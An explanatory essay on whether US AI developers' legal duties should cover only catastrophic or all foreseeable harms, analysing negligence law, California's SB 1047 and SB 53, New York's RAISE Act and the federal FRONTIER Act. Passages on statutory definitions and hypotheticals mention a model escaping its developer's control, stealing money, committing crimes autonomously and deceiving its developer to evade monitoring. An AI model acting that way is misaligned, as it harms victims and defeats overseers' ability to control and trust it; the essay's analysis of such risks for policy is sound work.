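# Should AI developers' legal duties cover only catastrophic harms or all foreseeable harms?

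## What a duty of care covers and what a harm threshold changes

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. In the United States it is the basis of negligence, the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that lets people sue those whose carelessness injured them. State and federal lawmakers have recently drafted such duties specifically for companies that develop AI models, and have had to choose which harms to include. A narrow duty covers only harms that a statute defines as catastrophic or critical, usually by number of casualties or amount of damage. A broad duty covers unreasonable risks of any foreseeable injury of a recognised kind, even to one person.

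Two cases show how a narrow duty and a broad one differ. In February 2024 a 14-year-old, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after forming an intense bond with a chatbot on Character.AI. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes the suit that his mother, Megan Garcia, brought against the company and Google. For the second case, suppose an AI model breaks into the computers of many businesses and costs them a total of $2 billion. A narrow duty that starts at $1 billion would probably require the developer to guard against the cyberattack, but it would not cover the death. A broad duty would cover the death but might cover only part of the losses from the cyberattack, because American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages to people who lose money without suffering injury or property damage, and much of the $2 billion could be that kind of loss.

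### How a negligence claim works

The Arizona Supreme Court's *Ernest Quiroz Et Ux v. Alcoa Inc* lists four things a claimant must prove: a duty to meet some standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages.

Judges decide whether a duty exists. Many of them look to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of tort principles by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, and courts should make exceptions only for whole classes of cases and for stated policy reasons. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (Hecht, 2009). The defendants had taken apart a trampoline and left the pieces about 38 feet from a road. A storm blew the top onto the road,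 and a driver who swerved to avoid it rolled his car. The trial court dismissed the case, reasoning that the owners owed no duty because the accident was unforeseeable. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed because foreseeability bears on whether the owners were careless, which a jury normally decides.

Not every state follows the Restatement's approach. Steenson (2023) reports that some courts still treat foreseeability as part of duty and some reject the approach outright. This matters to an AI company because a judge who finds no duty ends the case before trial.

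Section 7 also leaves a gap that could matter when a criminal misuses a model. Stapleton (2009) points out that the Restatement presumes a duty where conduct "creates a risk" of physical harm and no duty where it does not, but never defines the phrase. A developer could argue that the criminal created the risk. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think it plausible that many courts would hear such cases anyway, because developers acknowledge that misuse is possible. They expect states to differ, as states have over suits against gun manufacturers for mass shootings.

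Breach is the element that separates a foreseeable harm from an unreasonable risk. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, uses the example of driving at night, which is risky but not in itself negligent; driving far above the speed limit at night on a winding residential road could well be. Section 3 of the Restatement, which H2O's *Breach of Duty* reprints, names three main factors: how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how much of a burden the precautions would have imposed. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison as an inequality in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

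B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 million a year and removes a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that a model causes a $2 billion cyberattack. P × L is $2 million, so a reasonable developer installs it. A different $1 million safeguard that prevents, on average, one death every five years does equally well if a court values the life at $10 million. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows that size already counts in ordinary negligence, as one quantity to weigh against cost. A harm threshold works differently. Below the line the statutory rule does not apply at all, however likely the harm and however cheap the precaution.

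A duty covering all foreseeable harms does not make a developer pay for all foreseeable harms. A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people can foresee that some of them will be in distress and that a few may come to harm. But a claimant still has to show that the company failed to do something it should have done. Garcia's suit, for instance, alleges a lack of safeguards.

Causation has two parts. The breach must have been a cause in fact, which usually means that the injury would not have happened without it. That may be hard to prove. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, if a thief uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Under section 29 of the Restatement, the injury must also result from the risks that made the conduct careless. The Restatement gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child,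 and the child drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because his conduct was careless due to the risk of a shooting. By the same reasoning, a developer whose only failing was not testing whether its model could write computer worms would not be liable in negligence for a user's suicide.

### What existing law already covers

AI developers, like everyone else, already owe a broad duty of care covering physical injury and property damage, without any new statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law if a worm that its model wrote during testing escaped and damaged machines worldwide, or if a user told a model to make money and it hacked into bank accounts. They think the same of a company that releases a model without checking for misuse and so enables a criminal to build a destructive worm. Ramakrishnan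 writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product subject to product liability rules. A statute imposing a broad duty would therefore largely restate one that courts would apply anyway, though it may add a clearer standard, a penalty or a new power to sue.

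For purely economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to the loser's person or property, the presumption is against a duty of care. Justice Cuéllar (2019) explained why in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court. A gas storage field near Los Angeles leaked for four months from October 2015, and about 15,000 people had to relocate. Local businesses that lost their customers sued. The court accepted that such losses were foreseeable but held that the gas company owed the businesses no duty to guard against them. Foreseeability keeps claims for most physical harm within tolerable limits, but it sets almost no limit on claims for lost income, because when a business loses customers, its employees and suppliers lose money too, as do the suppliers' own suppliers. The claimants proposed a boundary of five miles from the leak, but the court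 saw no good reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles away and refuse one at 5.1. Cuéllar also drew on an argument from earlier cases that a business can insure its own income fairly easily, while insurers struggle to price a company's liability to an indefinite number of strangers.

The main exception is a "special relationship", where the claimant was the intended beneficiary of a transaction that the defendant mishandled. The standard example is an heir who loses a bequest because a notary prepared the will carelessly. The Restatement's volume on economic harm likewise recognises no general duty to avoid causing economic loss unintentionally. Its reporter, Farnsworth, concedes in *The Economic Loss Rule* that courts draw the boundaries differently from state to state. Cuéllar left open whether the same problems with drawing boundaries arise in cyberspace.

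A court hearing claims over the $2 billion cyberattack would therefore have to separate the losses by type. If a hospital patient died because the attack shut down equipment, the family would have an ordinary claim for physical harm. A factory could claim for machinery the attack wrecked. A shop that lost a week's sales because its payment processor was offline would probably get nothing, unless courts start treating cyberattacks differently from gas leaks.

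According to Ramakrishnan, negligence law similarly protects against emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone witnesses the careless killing of a close relative or is within the danger zone of a physically hazardous activity. This limit does not affect Garcia's claim, because her son's death is a physical harm, but it would block a claim by a minor who suffered severe distress from a chatbot's sexualised messages without bodily injury. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap.

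### The parts of a statutory harm definition

A statute with a harm threshold defines the harms it covers, usually by combining several conditions, instead of borrowing these categories from negligence law. For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have required reasonable care against "critical harm". SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is in force and requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing "catastrophic risk".

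SB 53's definition begins with the kinds of harm it counts, which are death, serious injury, and damage to or loss of property. It does not mention emotional harm. But it defines property to include intangible property, which helps cover a cyberattack that destroys data without damaging the machines. A narrow statute may therefore cover losses that a plaintiff might not recover in an ordinary negligence claim.

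A harm threshold also sets a minimum size for the harm. SB 53 applies when a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. SB 1047 set its threshold at "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage.

Limits on how a harm is caused can exclude as much as limits on its size, though public argument tends to concentrate on size. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a model that does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. If the legislature lowered the casualty figure to one, the chatbot death would probably still not be covered, because the listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft. The $2 billion cyberattack could also be excluded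 if a human hacker directed the model throughout.

The definition also has to specify how much the model must contribute to the harm, since it will seldom be the only cause. SB 1047 used "caused or materially enabled", and SB 53 refers to a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. Neither definition specifies how much help is material. Both exclude certain information that people could obtain elsewhere, so a model that repeats a widely published recipe for a poison would not count.

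The remaining condition, and the easiest to overlook, is aggregation, the adding up of separate injuries. SB 53 requires the harm to arise from "a single incident". Suppose the $2 billion consists of a thousand break-ins over a year at $2 million each. A court would have to decide whether that is one incident or a thousand, and if it is a thousand, each falls far below $1 billion. SB 1047 expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. The same difficulty arises with deaths, since sixty suicides among the users of one chatbot look like sixty incidents, even if a single design decision led to them all.

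### Four jobs a threshold can do

A harm definition has no effect until a statute attaches a consequence to it. There are at least four possible consequences, and two bills with the same numerical harm thresholds can have opposite effects.

A harm threshold can define which harms a developer must guard against, as it did in SB 1047. It then applies to harm that might happen, so a developer could breach the duty with a reckless release that hurt nobody, and a public official could act before anyone was injured.

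A statute can instead give victims a private right of action, meaning they can sue for damages under the statute, once the harm passes the threshold. The threshold then applies to the harm that actually occurred. If it is set at more than 50 deaths, for example, a developer's liability can depend on whether a 51st person dies.

A legislature can also impose strict liability for harms above the threshold, so that victims need not prove the developer was careless. Strict liability does not require a threshold, however. Rhode Island's S0358, as AI Frontiers described it in June 2025, came close to strict liability for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model's conduct would have counted as negligent or intentional had a human done the same.

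Finally, the threshold can mark out the harms for which a developer has immunity, the use that Illinois's SB 3444 makes of it.

The table shows how each rule applies to the two opening cases, assuming a $1 billion threshold, a cyberattack that meets every other condition, and a statute that otherwise leaves negligence law unchanged.

| What the threshold does | One death after a chatbot conversation | Cyberattack costing $2 billion |
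|---|---|---|
| Defines required precautions | No statutory duty to guard against it; family can sue in negligence | Developer must take precautions in advance |
| Opens a claim for damages | Family can sue only in negligence | Victims can also sue under the statute |
| Makes liability strict | Family must prove carelessness | Victims need not prove carelessness |
| Grants immunity | Family can sue in negligence | Victims lose claims they would otherwise have |

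With immunity, the developer faces less liability for the larger harm. The family's position is the same in every row because it depends on negligence law. Whether the family keeps its negligence claim depends on a different part of the statute.

### Savings clauses and displacement

A savings clause states that a statute leaves other legal claims intact. A narrow statute that contains one adds to negligence law without replacing any of it. Garcia could not sue under a statute that covers only catastrophes, but she would keep her negligence claim.

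A legislature can also modify or displace tort law, most of which judges make. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up a special system of liability and compulsory insurance for civilian nuclear power. A statute could similarly make its own remedy the only one available against AI developers. If that remedy covered only losses of at least $1 billion, anyone with a smaller loss would have no claim. The law would appear to add an obligation for the worst cases while exempting developers from liability for all others. The danger is greatest with federal legislation, because Congress can displace the tort law of all fifty states at once.

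If a statute contains neither provision, ordinary claims will usually survive, because courts treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, not a complete defence, unless the legislature has specified otherwise. The statute's definition of harm can still affect those claims indirectly. Courts often treat a statutory violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but only for claimants who suffered the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. A developer's violation of a rule about mass-casualty risks would therefore give victims of a mass-casualty event a strong argument, but would help the family of a single chatbot user much less.

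Some bills displace ordinary claims only for developers that meet certain conditions. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813 proposed to shield developers from liability if they complied with third-party standards. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such shields weaken the incentive to do more than the standards require. A shield can also cover harms that the standards don't address. If the standards dealt only with weapons and cyberattacks but the shield covered every injury, a developer could defeat a claim over a user's suicide by showing that it had tested whether its model would help with bioweapons.

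## California's SB 1047: a duty of care limited to critical harms

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have created a narrow duty of care for developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. No court ever interpreted it, so the meaning of several terms is still open to argument.

The bill applied only to certain models and only to harms it called "critical". A "covered model" was mainly one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what was used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June.

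### Four kinds of critical harm

The enrolled bill, meaning the final text that both houses passed, listed four kinds of critical harm:

- The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model must carry out the attacks or give precise instructions for them.
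- Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct under limited human oversight. The conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It must also be something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
- Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

In each case the model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm.

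The bill used the term "mass casualties" in three of its four items but did not define it, whereas SB 53 uses a number. The weapons item also had no dollar figure as an alternative to casualties. If someone had used a model's help to build a radiological device that killed nobody but made a city centre unusable, the clean-up cost would not have counted under that item, however large. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, had asked the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to fix this. The institute's letter appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analyses the version Wiener put forward in March.

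The fourth item might have covered the radiological device. It is a catch-all that makes the definition broader than the $500 million figure suggests. A court would have had to decide what "comparable severity" means when one of the benchmarks is an undefined number of casualties.

The $2 billion cyberattack on businesses easily exceeds $500 million, but the second item covers only attacks on critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. Hacking a thousand shops and offices would probably not qualify. The third item would cover the attack if the model acted largely on its own, but if a human hacker directed the model throughout, only the catch-all could apply.

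It is also unclear whether harm from separate incidents could be added up under the third item, which neither permits nor forbids it. The bill's wording about a series of attacks applies only to the second item. A lawyer could have argued that dozens of deaths among one chatbot's users were mass casualties resulting from the model's conduct, but would also have had to show that a human who sent the same messages would have committed a crime.

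Three exclusions followed the list. The most important applied to harm caused by information, such as a published poison recipe, that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. Another applied to models that formed part of other software. For example, if a hacking program used a covered model only to translate its menus, the model's developer would not have been responsible for what the program did. The last applied to harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

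### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep detailed records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

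Under the bill, courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care were to consider how good its safety protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could not have escaped liability just by showing that its competitors took no more care than it did.

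### How the wording changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of the bill between June 5 and August 22 alone. The table compares the March version, the version the Assembly committee proposed in June, and the enrolled text.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm |
| Standard for developers | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
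| Where mass casualties count | Weapons | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crime | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime under limited oversight |
| Crimes that count | Any criminal conduct | Serious or violent felonies | Crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Help available elsewhere | Harm must be significantly more difficult without a covered model | Excludes publicly accessible information | Excludes information reasonably accessible from other sources |

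In the March version, a model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. A developer that could reasonably rule this out avoided most of the bill's requirements. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to make this judgement before training, when there was no model to test. The Senate committee replied in its analysis that the bill only required developers to determine whether they could make the judgement, and that those who could not were free to train the model with safeguards.

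In June the Assembly committee abolished the exemption, by then called the "limited duty exemption". This broadened the duty, because every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol and assess the risks, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The change from "hazardous capability" to "critical harm" mostly simplified the wording, since the earlier draft used both terms and defined one by reference to the other.

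Dropping the "significantly more difficult" test had a larger effect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Under the old test, the robot might not have counted, because its creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it. Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had meant the test to exclude only information available elsewhere, so the committee replaced it with an exclusion for public information. The robot would still have had to cause mass casualties to count. The committee called its own solution imperfect, partly because information online might have come from another advanced AI model. The enrolled text partly fixed this by requiring the information to be available from sources other than a covered model.

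In another June amendment, the committee added mass casualties to the bill's items on cyberattacks and autonomous crime. Under the March wording, a cyberattack on hospitals that killed hundreds of patients but caused just $50 million of damage would have qualified as a critical harm only through the catch-all.

Later amendments broadened the bill's coverage in some ways and narrowed it in others. The June version covered a model's autonomous conduct only if it amounted to a serious or violent felony. The enrolled text included more crimes, so it would have applied more easily to a model that defrauded people of $500 million. It also replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight", which allowed for some supervision. But a model's help now had to be material. For cyberattacks, the model had to do the hacking itself or give precise instructions, so general advice about how hackers get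 into a power company's network would no longer have been enough.

The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". This changed how much developers had to do about critical harm, but not which harms were covered. Opponents had complained that developers would have to prove their models safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that the earlier text said reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but suggests that this misunderstanding probably contributed to the term's removal. Brookings expected the new standard to be less rigorous and more predictable, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

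The difference would have mattered most where the available tests were poor. A developer that ran the best tests in the industry might still have been unable to give reasonable assurance about its model, but it would have had a good argument that it had taken reasonable care. That argument would not have been a complete defence, because the enrolled text still banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that clause does not mention how careful the developer had been.

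### Penalties for harm below the threshold

The bill required developers to guard against critical harms, but the attorney general could seek a large penalty even if no critical harm had occurred. Section 22606 of the enrolled text allowed such a penalty for any violation of the bill that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It set no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

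SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. If that computing power cost $200 million, the caps were $20 million and $60 million.

Suppose a developer's protocol included a safeguard against cyberattacks on hospitals, but the developer released its model without that safeguard. A criminal then used the model to attack a hospital, and one patient died. Although one death does not amount to mass casualties, the developer had broken the rule that it must implement its protocol. If the patient died because of that violation, the attorney general could have sought the full 10% penalty.

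The words "violation" and "causes" kept this from becoming a broad duty. A developer that took every reasonable precaution against weapons, cyberattacks and the other critical harms would not have violated the bill by doing nothing to protect distressed teenagers, so it would have faced no penalty if a teenager died after talking to its chatbot. A developer that skipped its bioweapons tests would also have faced no penalty for such a death, because the missing tests would not have caused it.

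The bill may also have reached some ordinary harms, because its definition of a protocol referred to the risks of developing and operating a model in general, and developers had to implement their protocols as written. If a developer put suicide safeguards in its protocol and then ignored them, the attorney general could have argued that the developer had violated the bill and that the violation caused a death. If courts had accepted that argument, developers would have had a reason to leave ordinary harms out of their protocols.

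The attorney general could also have sought an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Under the enrolled text, the percentage penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but an injunction did not. The June version had allowed injunctions and damages only in response to harm or an imminent threat, while the committee's summary lists no such condition for the percentage penalties.

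### The dispute over the $500 million figure

The $500 million figure therefore helped define which precautions developers had to take, not how much harm had to occur before they faced a penalty. Several published accounts of the bill, including some by its supporters, confused the two.

The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, gives two readings of its penalty provision in *Guide to SB 1047*. In his short summary, he writes that the attorney general can fine a developer only if its violation causes or materially enables a critical harm. In his later clause-by-clause analysis, he quotes the provision and writes that fines require actual harm or an imminent risk, which matches the bill's text.

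The Brookings commentary, written to correct misrepresentations of the bill, made a similar mistake. It said that after the final amendments the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had already happened. In fact, the attorney general could also sue over smaller harms and could seek an injunction earlier.

The Columbia Journalism Review made the opposite error. It described critical harm as including any act that causes death, serious injury or property loss and would be an intentional crime if a human did it, omitting the bill's requirement of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Under that definition, developers would have had a duty to prevent a single killing. In *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the Los Angeles Times wrote that the attorney general could hold developers liable if their models caused "harm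 or imminent threats to public safety". This is close to the penalty clause, but the clause also required that the developer had violated the bill.

These mistakes are understandable, because the phrase "critical harm" appears throughout the section on developers' duties, while the penalty clause comes later and uses ordinary words such as "death" and "bodily harm". But they matter for judging the bill. Readers who believed the Brookings version would have thought that a careless developer risked nothing until a catastrophe was close, while those who believed the Columbia Journalism Review would have thought that the bill regulated everyday accidents and crimes.

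### The sponsors' case for a narrow duty

In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate committee's analysis sets out their arguments alongside Wiener's.

The bill's supporters argued mainly from the severity of the harms. The Center for AI Safety warned of severe consequences for public safety and cited a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of experts, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It also quoted METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as saying it was no longer obvious that models more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a question-and-answer page by the bill's supporters, acknowledged that existing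 models did not have such capabilities but argued that developers should start taking precautions because models trained in the next couple of years might.

Ordinary lawsuits also work less well when harms are severe. A negligence claim compensates victims after they are injured, but a company that caused $50 billion of damage might not be able to pay for it, and no payment helps the people who died. If a harm is too large for anyone to compensate, it makes sense to let a public official act before it happens. This is a good reason to include catastrophes in a statutory duty, but it doesn't justify excluding smaller harms, since a broad duty would cover catastrophes as well.

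Wiener also stressed that the bill applied to a "very small handful" of developers and that the vast majority of startups would have no new duties. Encode Justice likewise argued that it would not burden smaller companies or academics. But the $100 million training-cost threshold protected them, not the limit to critical harms. The legislature could have kept that threshold and still required the same few companies to guard against ordinary injuries.

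A better argument for limiting the harms was that developers would know what to look for. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* explained that the earlier "hazardous capability" threshold left out false statements by chatbots, bias, phishing and scams. A company could test whether a model could help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure without anticipating everything that could go wrong in millions of conversations. Seven leading companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models for biological and cybersecurity risks before release.

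The catch-all and the missing definition of mass casualties made these limits less clear. They gave some basis to a complaint from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that the bill made developers guard against "every conceivable harm", though that was an exaggeration. The $500 million figure caused a different problem. The Future of Life Institute called it remarkably high and said that developers would find it extremely hard to assess in early testing. The institute wanted Wiener to remove the figure, so that a model able to help with attacks on critical infrastructure would need safeguards whatever the likely damage.

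A test can show that a model writes working code for breaking into a hospital's computers, but it can hardly show whether the attack would cost $400 million or $600 million. A cautious developer would probably have used the same safeguards for both. The duty might then have prevented some smaller cyberattacks too, though it would have done nothing about harms of a different kind, such as suicides.

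### The objection that the bill gave false reassurance

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had similarly argued in the spring that a model's size was a poor measure of its risk.

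Most of Newsom's criticism concerns which models the bill covered. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not ask for a lower harm threshold. But his point about high-risk settings also applies to which harms the bill covered. Suppose a hospital uses a small AI model to recommend drug doses, and a wrong recommendation kills a patient. SB 1047 would not have applied, because the model cost too little to train. Even without the minimum training cost, the bill would not have covered this case, because the death of one patient is not a critical harm.

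Supporters could reply that other law already covered such cases. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and SB 1047 contained two savings clauses that preserved existing duties and remedies. The March version also directed a proposed state agency to draft jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. Wiener said that the bill would "not address all of AI's risks and harms", and Newsom said that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

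The same reply raises the question of what the bill added, because negligence law also covers physical harm in a catastrophe. According to thezvi, the bill would mainly have added transparency by requiring developers to publish their protocols and test results, so that others could notice a bad plan before it led to harm. It would also have given the attorney general clear authority to sue.

Because of these additions, existing law only partly answers Newsom's objection. The family of a patient or a chatbot user could still have sued, but usually only after a death or injury, while the bill's published protocols and yearly audits would have dealt with critical harms in advance. A developer could have passed its audit without doing anything to protect children from harmful conversations, and a parent who read about the audit might have concluded that the chatbot was safe. Newsom offered no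 evidence that people would misunderstand the law this way, but the errors in the press and at Brookings make such a misunderstanding more plausible, since those writers had studied the bill more closely than most parents would.

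## Later laws and drafts built on catastrophic-risk thresholds

Later laws and proposals kept much of SB 1047's definition of harm. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, and several 2026 proposals in Congress cover much the same harms: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and crimes that a model commits on its own. The state laws mainly require developers to plan for catastrophes, publish their plans and report incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care. A duty of care limited to catastrophic risk came up again only in September 2026, in negotiations among three US senators.

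### What California's SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law keeps SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its minimum training cost. Most of its obligations fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train models above that threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

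These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, publish the results of their assessments, report major incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the law a first step towards transparency but objected that it lacks verification. An earlier version of the bill had required independent audits from 2030. The bill's drafters removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

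Suppose a developer's framework says it will check for bioweapons risk by asking its model twenty questions, and the developer then does so. It has probably complied with SB 53, even if its competitors run tests for months. Under SB 1047, a court would have compared the developer's methods with its competitors' and could have found the developer's unreasonable. SB 53's definition of harm therefore has less effect than SB 1047's would have had. It determines which risks a company has to write about, but the company largely decides how much to do about them.

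Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A person injured in a catastrophe cannot sue for damages under the act and would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules cover some harms below the catastrophic threshold. Its definitions, which Counsel Stack reprints, list four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which must meet the statutory threshold. Two others are the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, if either results in the death or bodily injury of even one person. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased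 catastrophic risk. Sewell Setzer's death fits none of the four, since nobody had stolen the chatbot or lost control of it.

### How the new wording changed what counts

SB 53 raised the financial threshold from SB 1047's $500 million to $1 billion. A cyberattack that does $700 million of damage now falls below the threshold, unless it also kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. SB 53 also counts only damage to property or loss of it, whereas SB 1047 referred to "damage" from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an attack on a payment network destroyed $700 million worth of data and equipment and cost shops $1.3 billion in sales, a court might decide that the lost sales are not property and count only the $700 million.

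SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a number, which made the definition clearer but not necessarily narrower. A California court could have interpreted "mass casualties" to mean well over 50 people or far fewer. One federal statute, for example, defines "mass killings" as three or more deaths in a single incident. SB 53 counts serious injuries together with deaths, so a chemical release that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would qualify. The law does not define a serious injury, and in a borderline case that could matter more than the number.

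SB 53 widened coverage in some ways. It covers a radiological device that makes a city centre unusable without killing anyone, if the damage to property exceeds $1 billion. SB 1047 could have covered such a device only through its catch-all. SB 53 also dropped the requirement that a cyberattack hit critical infrastructure, and it added a model's escape from its developer's or user's control as a separate way to cause a catastrophe, even if the model commits no crime.

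SB 53, on the other hand, has no catch-all and generally leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs. SB 1047 would have covered a hacker's use of a model's precise instructions to shut down a power grid, but SB 53 probably does not, however much damage the attack does. Besides the exclusion for public information, SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

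SB 53 does not define the "single incident" from which the harm must arise, so whether separate losses count together may depend on whether they share a cause. Suppose a model escapes from its developer's computers and steals $4 million from each of 500 companies over six months. The developer could say that these are 500 incidents. The attorney general could answer that the escape was a single incident and the thefts were its results. That argument would be weaker if 500 customers had each used the same model to steal, because the only event connecting their thefts would be the model's release.

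### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became a disclosure law before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 would have imposed a similar prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's approach.

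New York's amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the two states' definitions as closely matched. Both require a single incident, and both generally require actual harm before an event becomes a critical safety incident, although SB 53's deception category is an exception to the harm requirement.

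When New York adopted California's definition, it lowered its casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50 but dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The amended law therefore covers more harms than the original but requires developers to do less to prevent them.

Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. It is separate from SB 3444, which would give developers immunity. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as "closely related" statutes. The federal bill would override state requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the summary says this provision is aimed at laws like these three.

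### The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe

That federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a draft they had circulated in June as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The June draft, according to FPF, did not require the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident, but the July bill does, as the states do.

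The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same thresholds as California. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. For a model's help with a weapon to count, California requires it to be "expert-level," but the bill requires only that it not be publicly available. The bill also adds "cyber weapon" to the list. The hacker who used a model to shut down a power grid would probably be covered again if the attack were large enough, although the bill does not define a cyber weapon.

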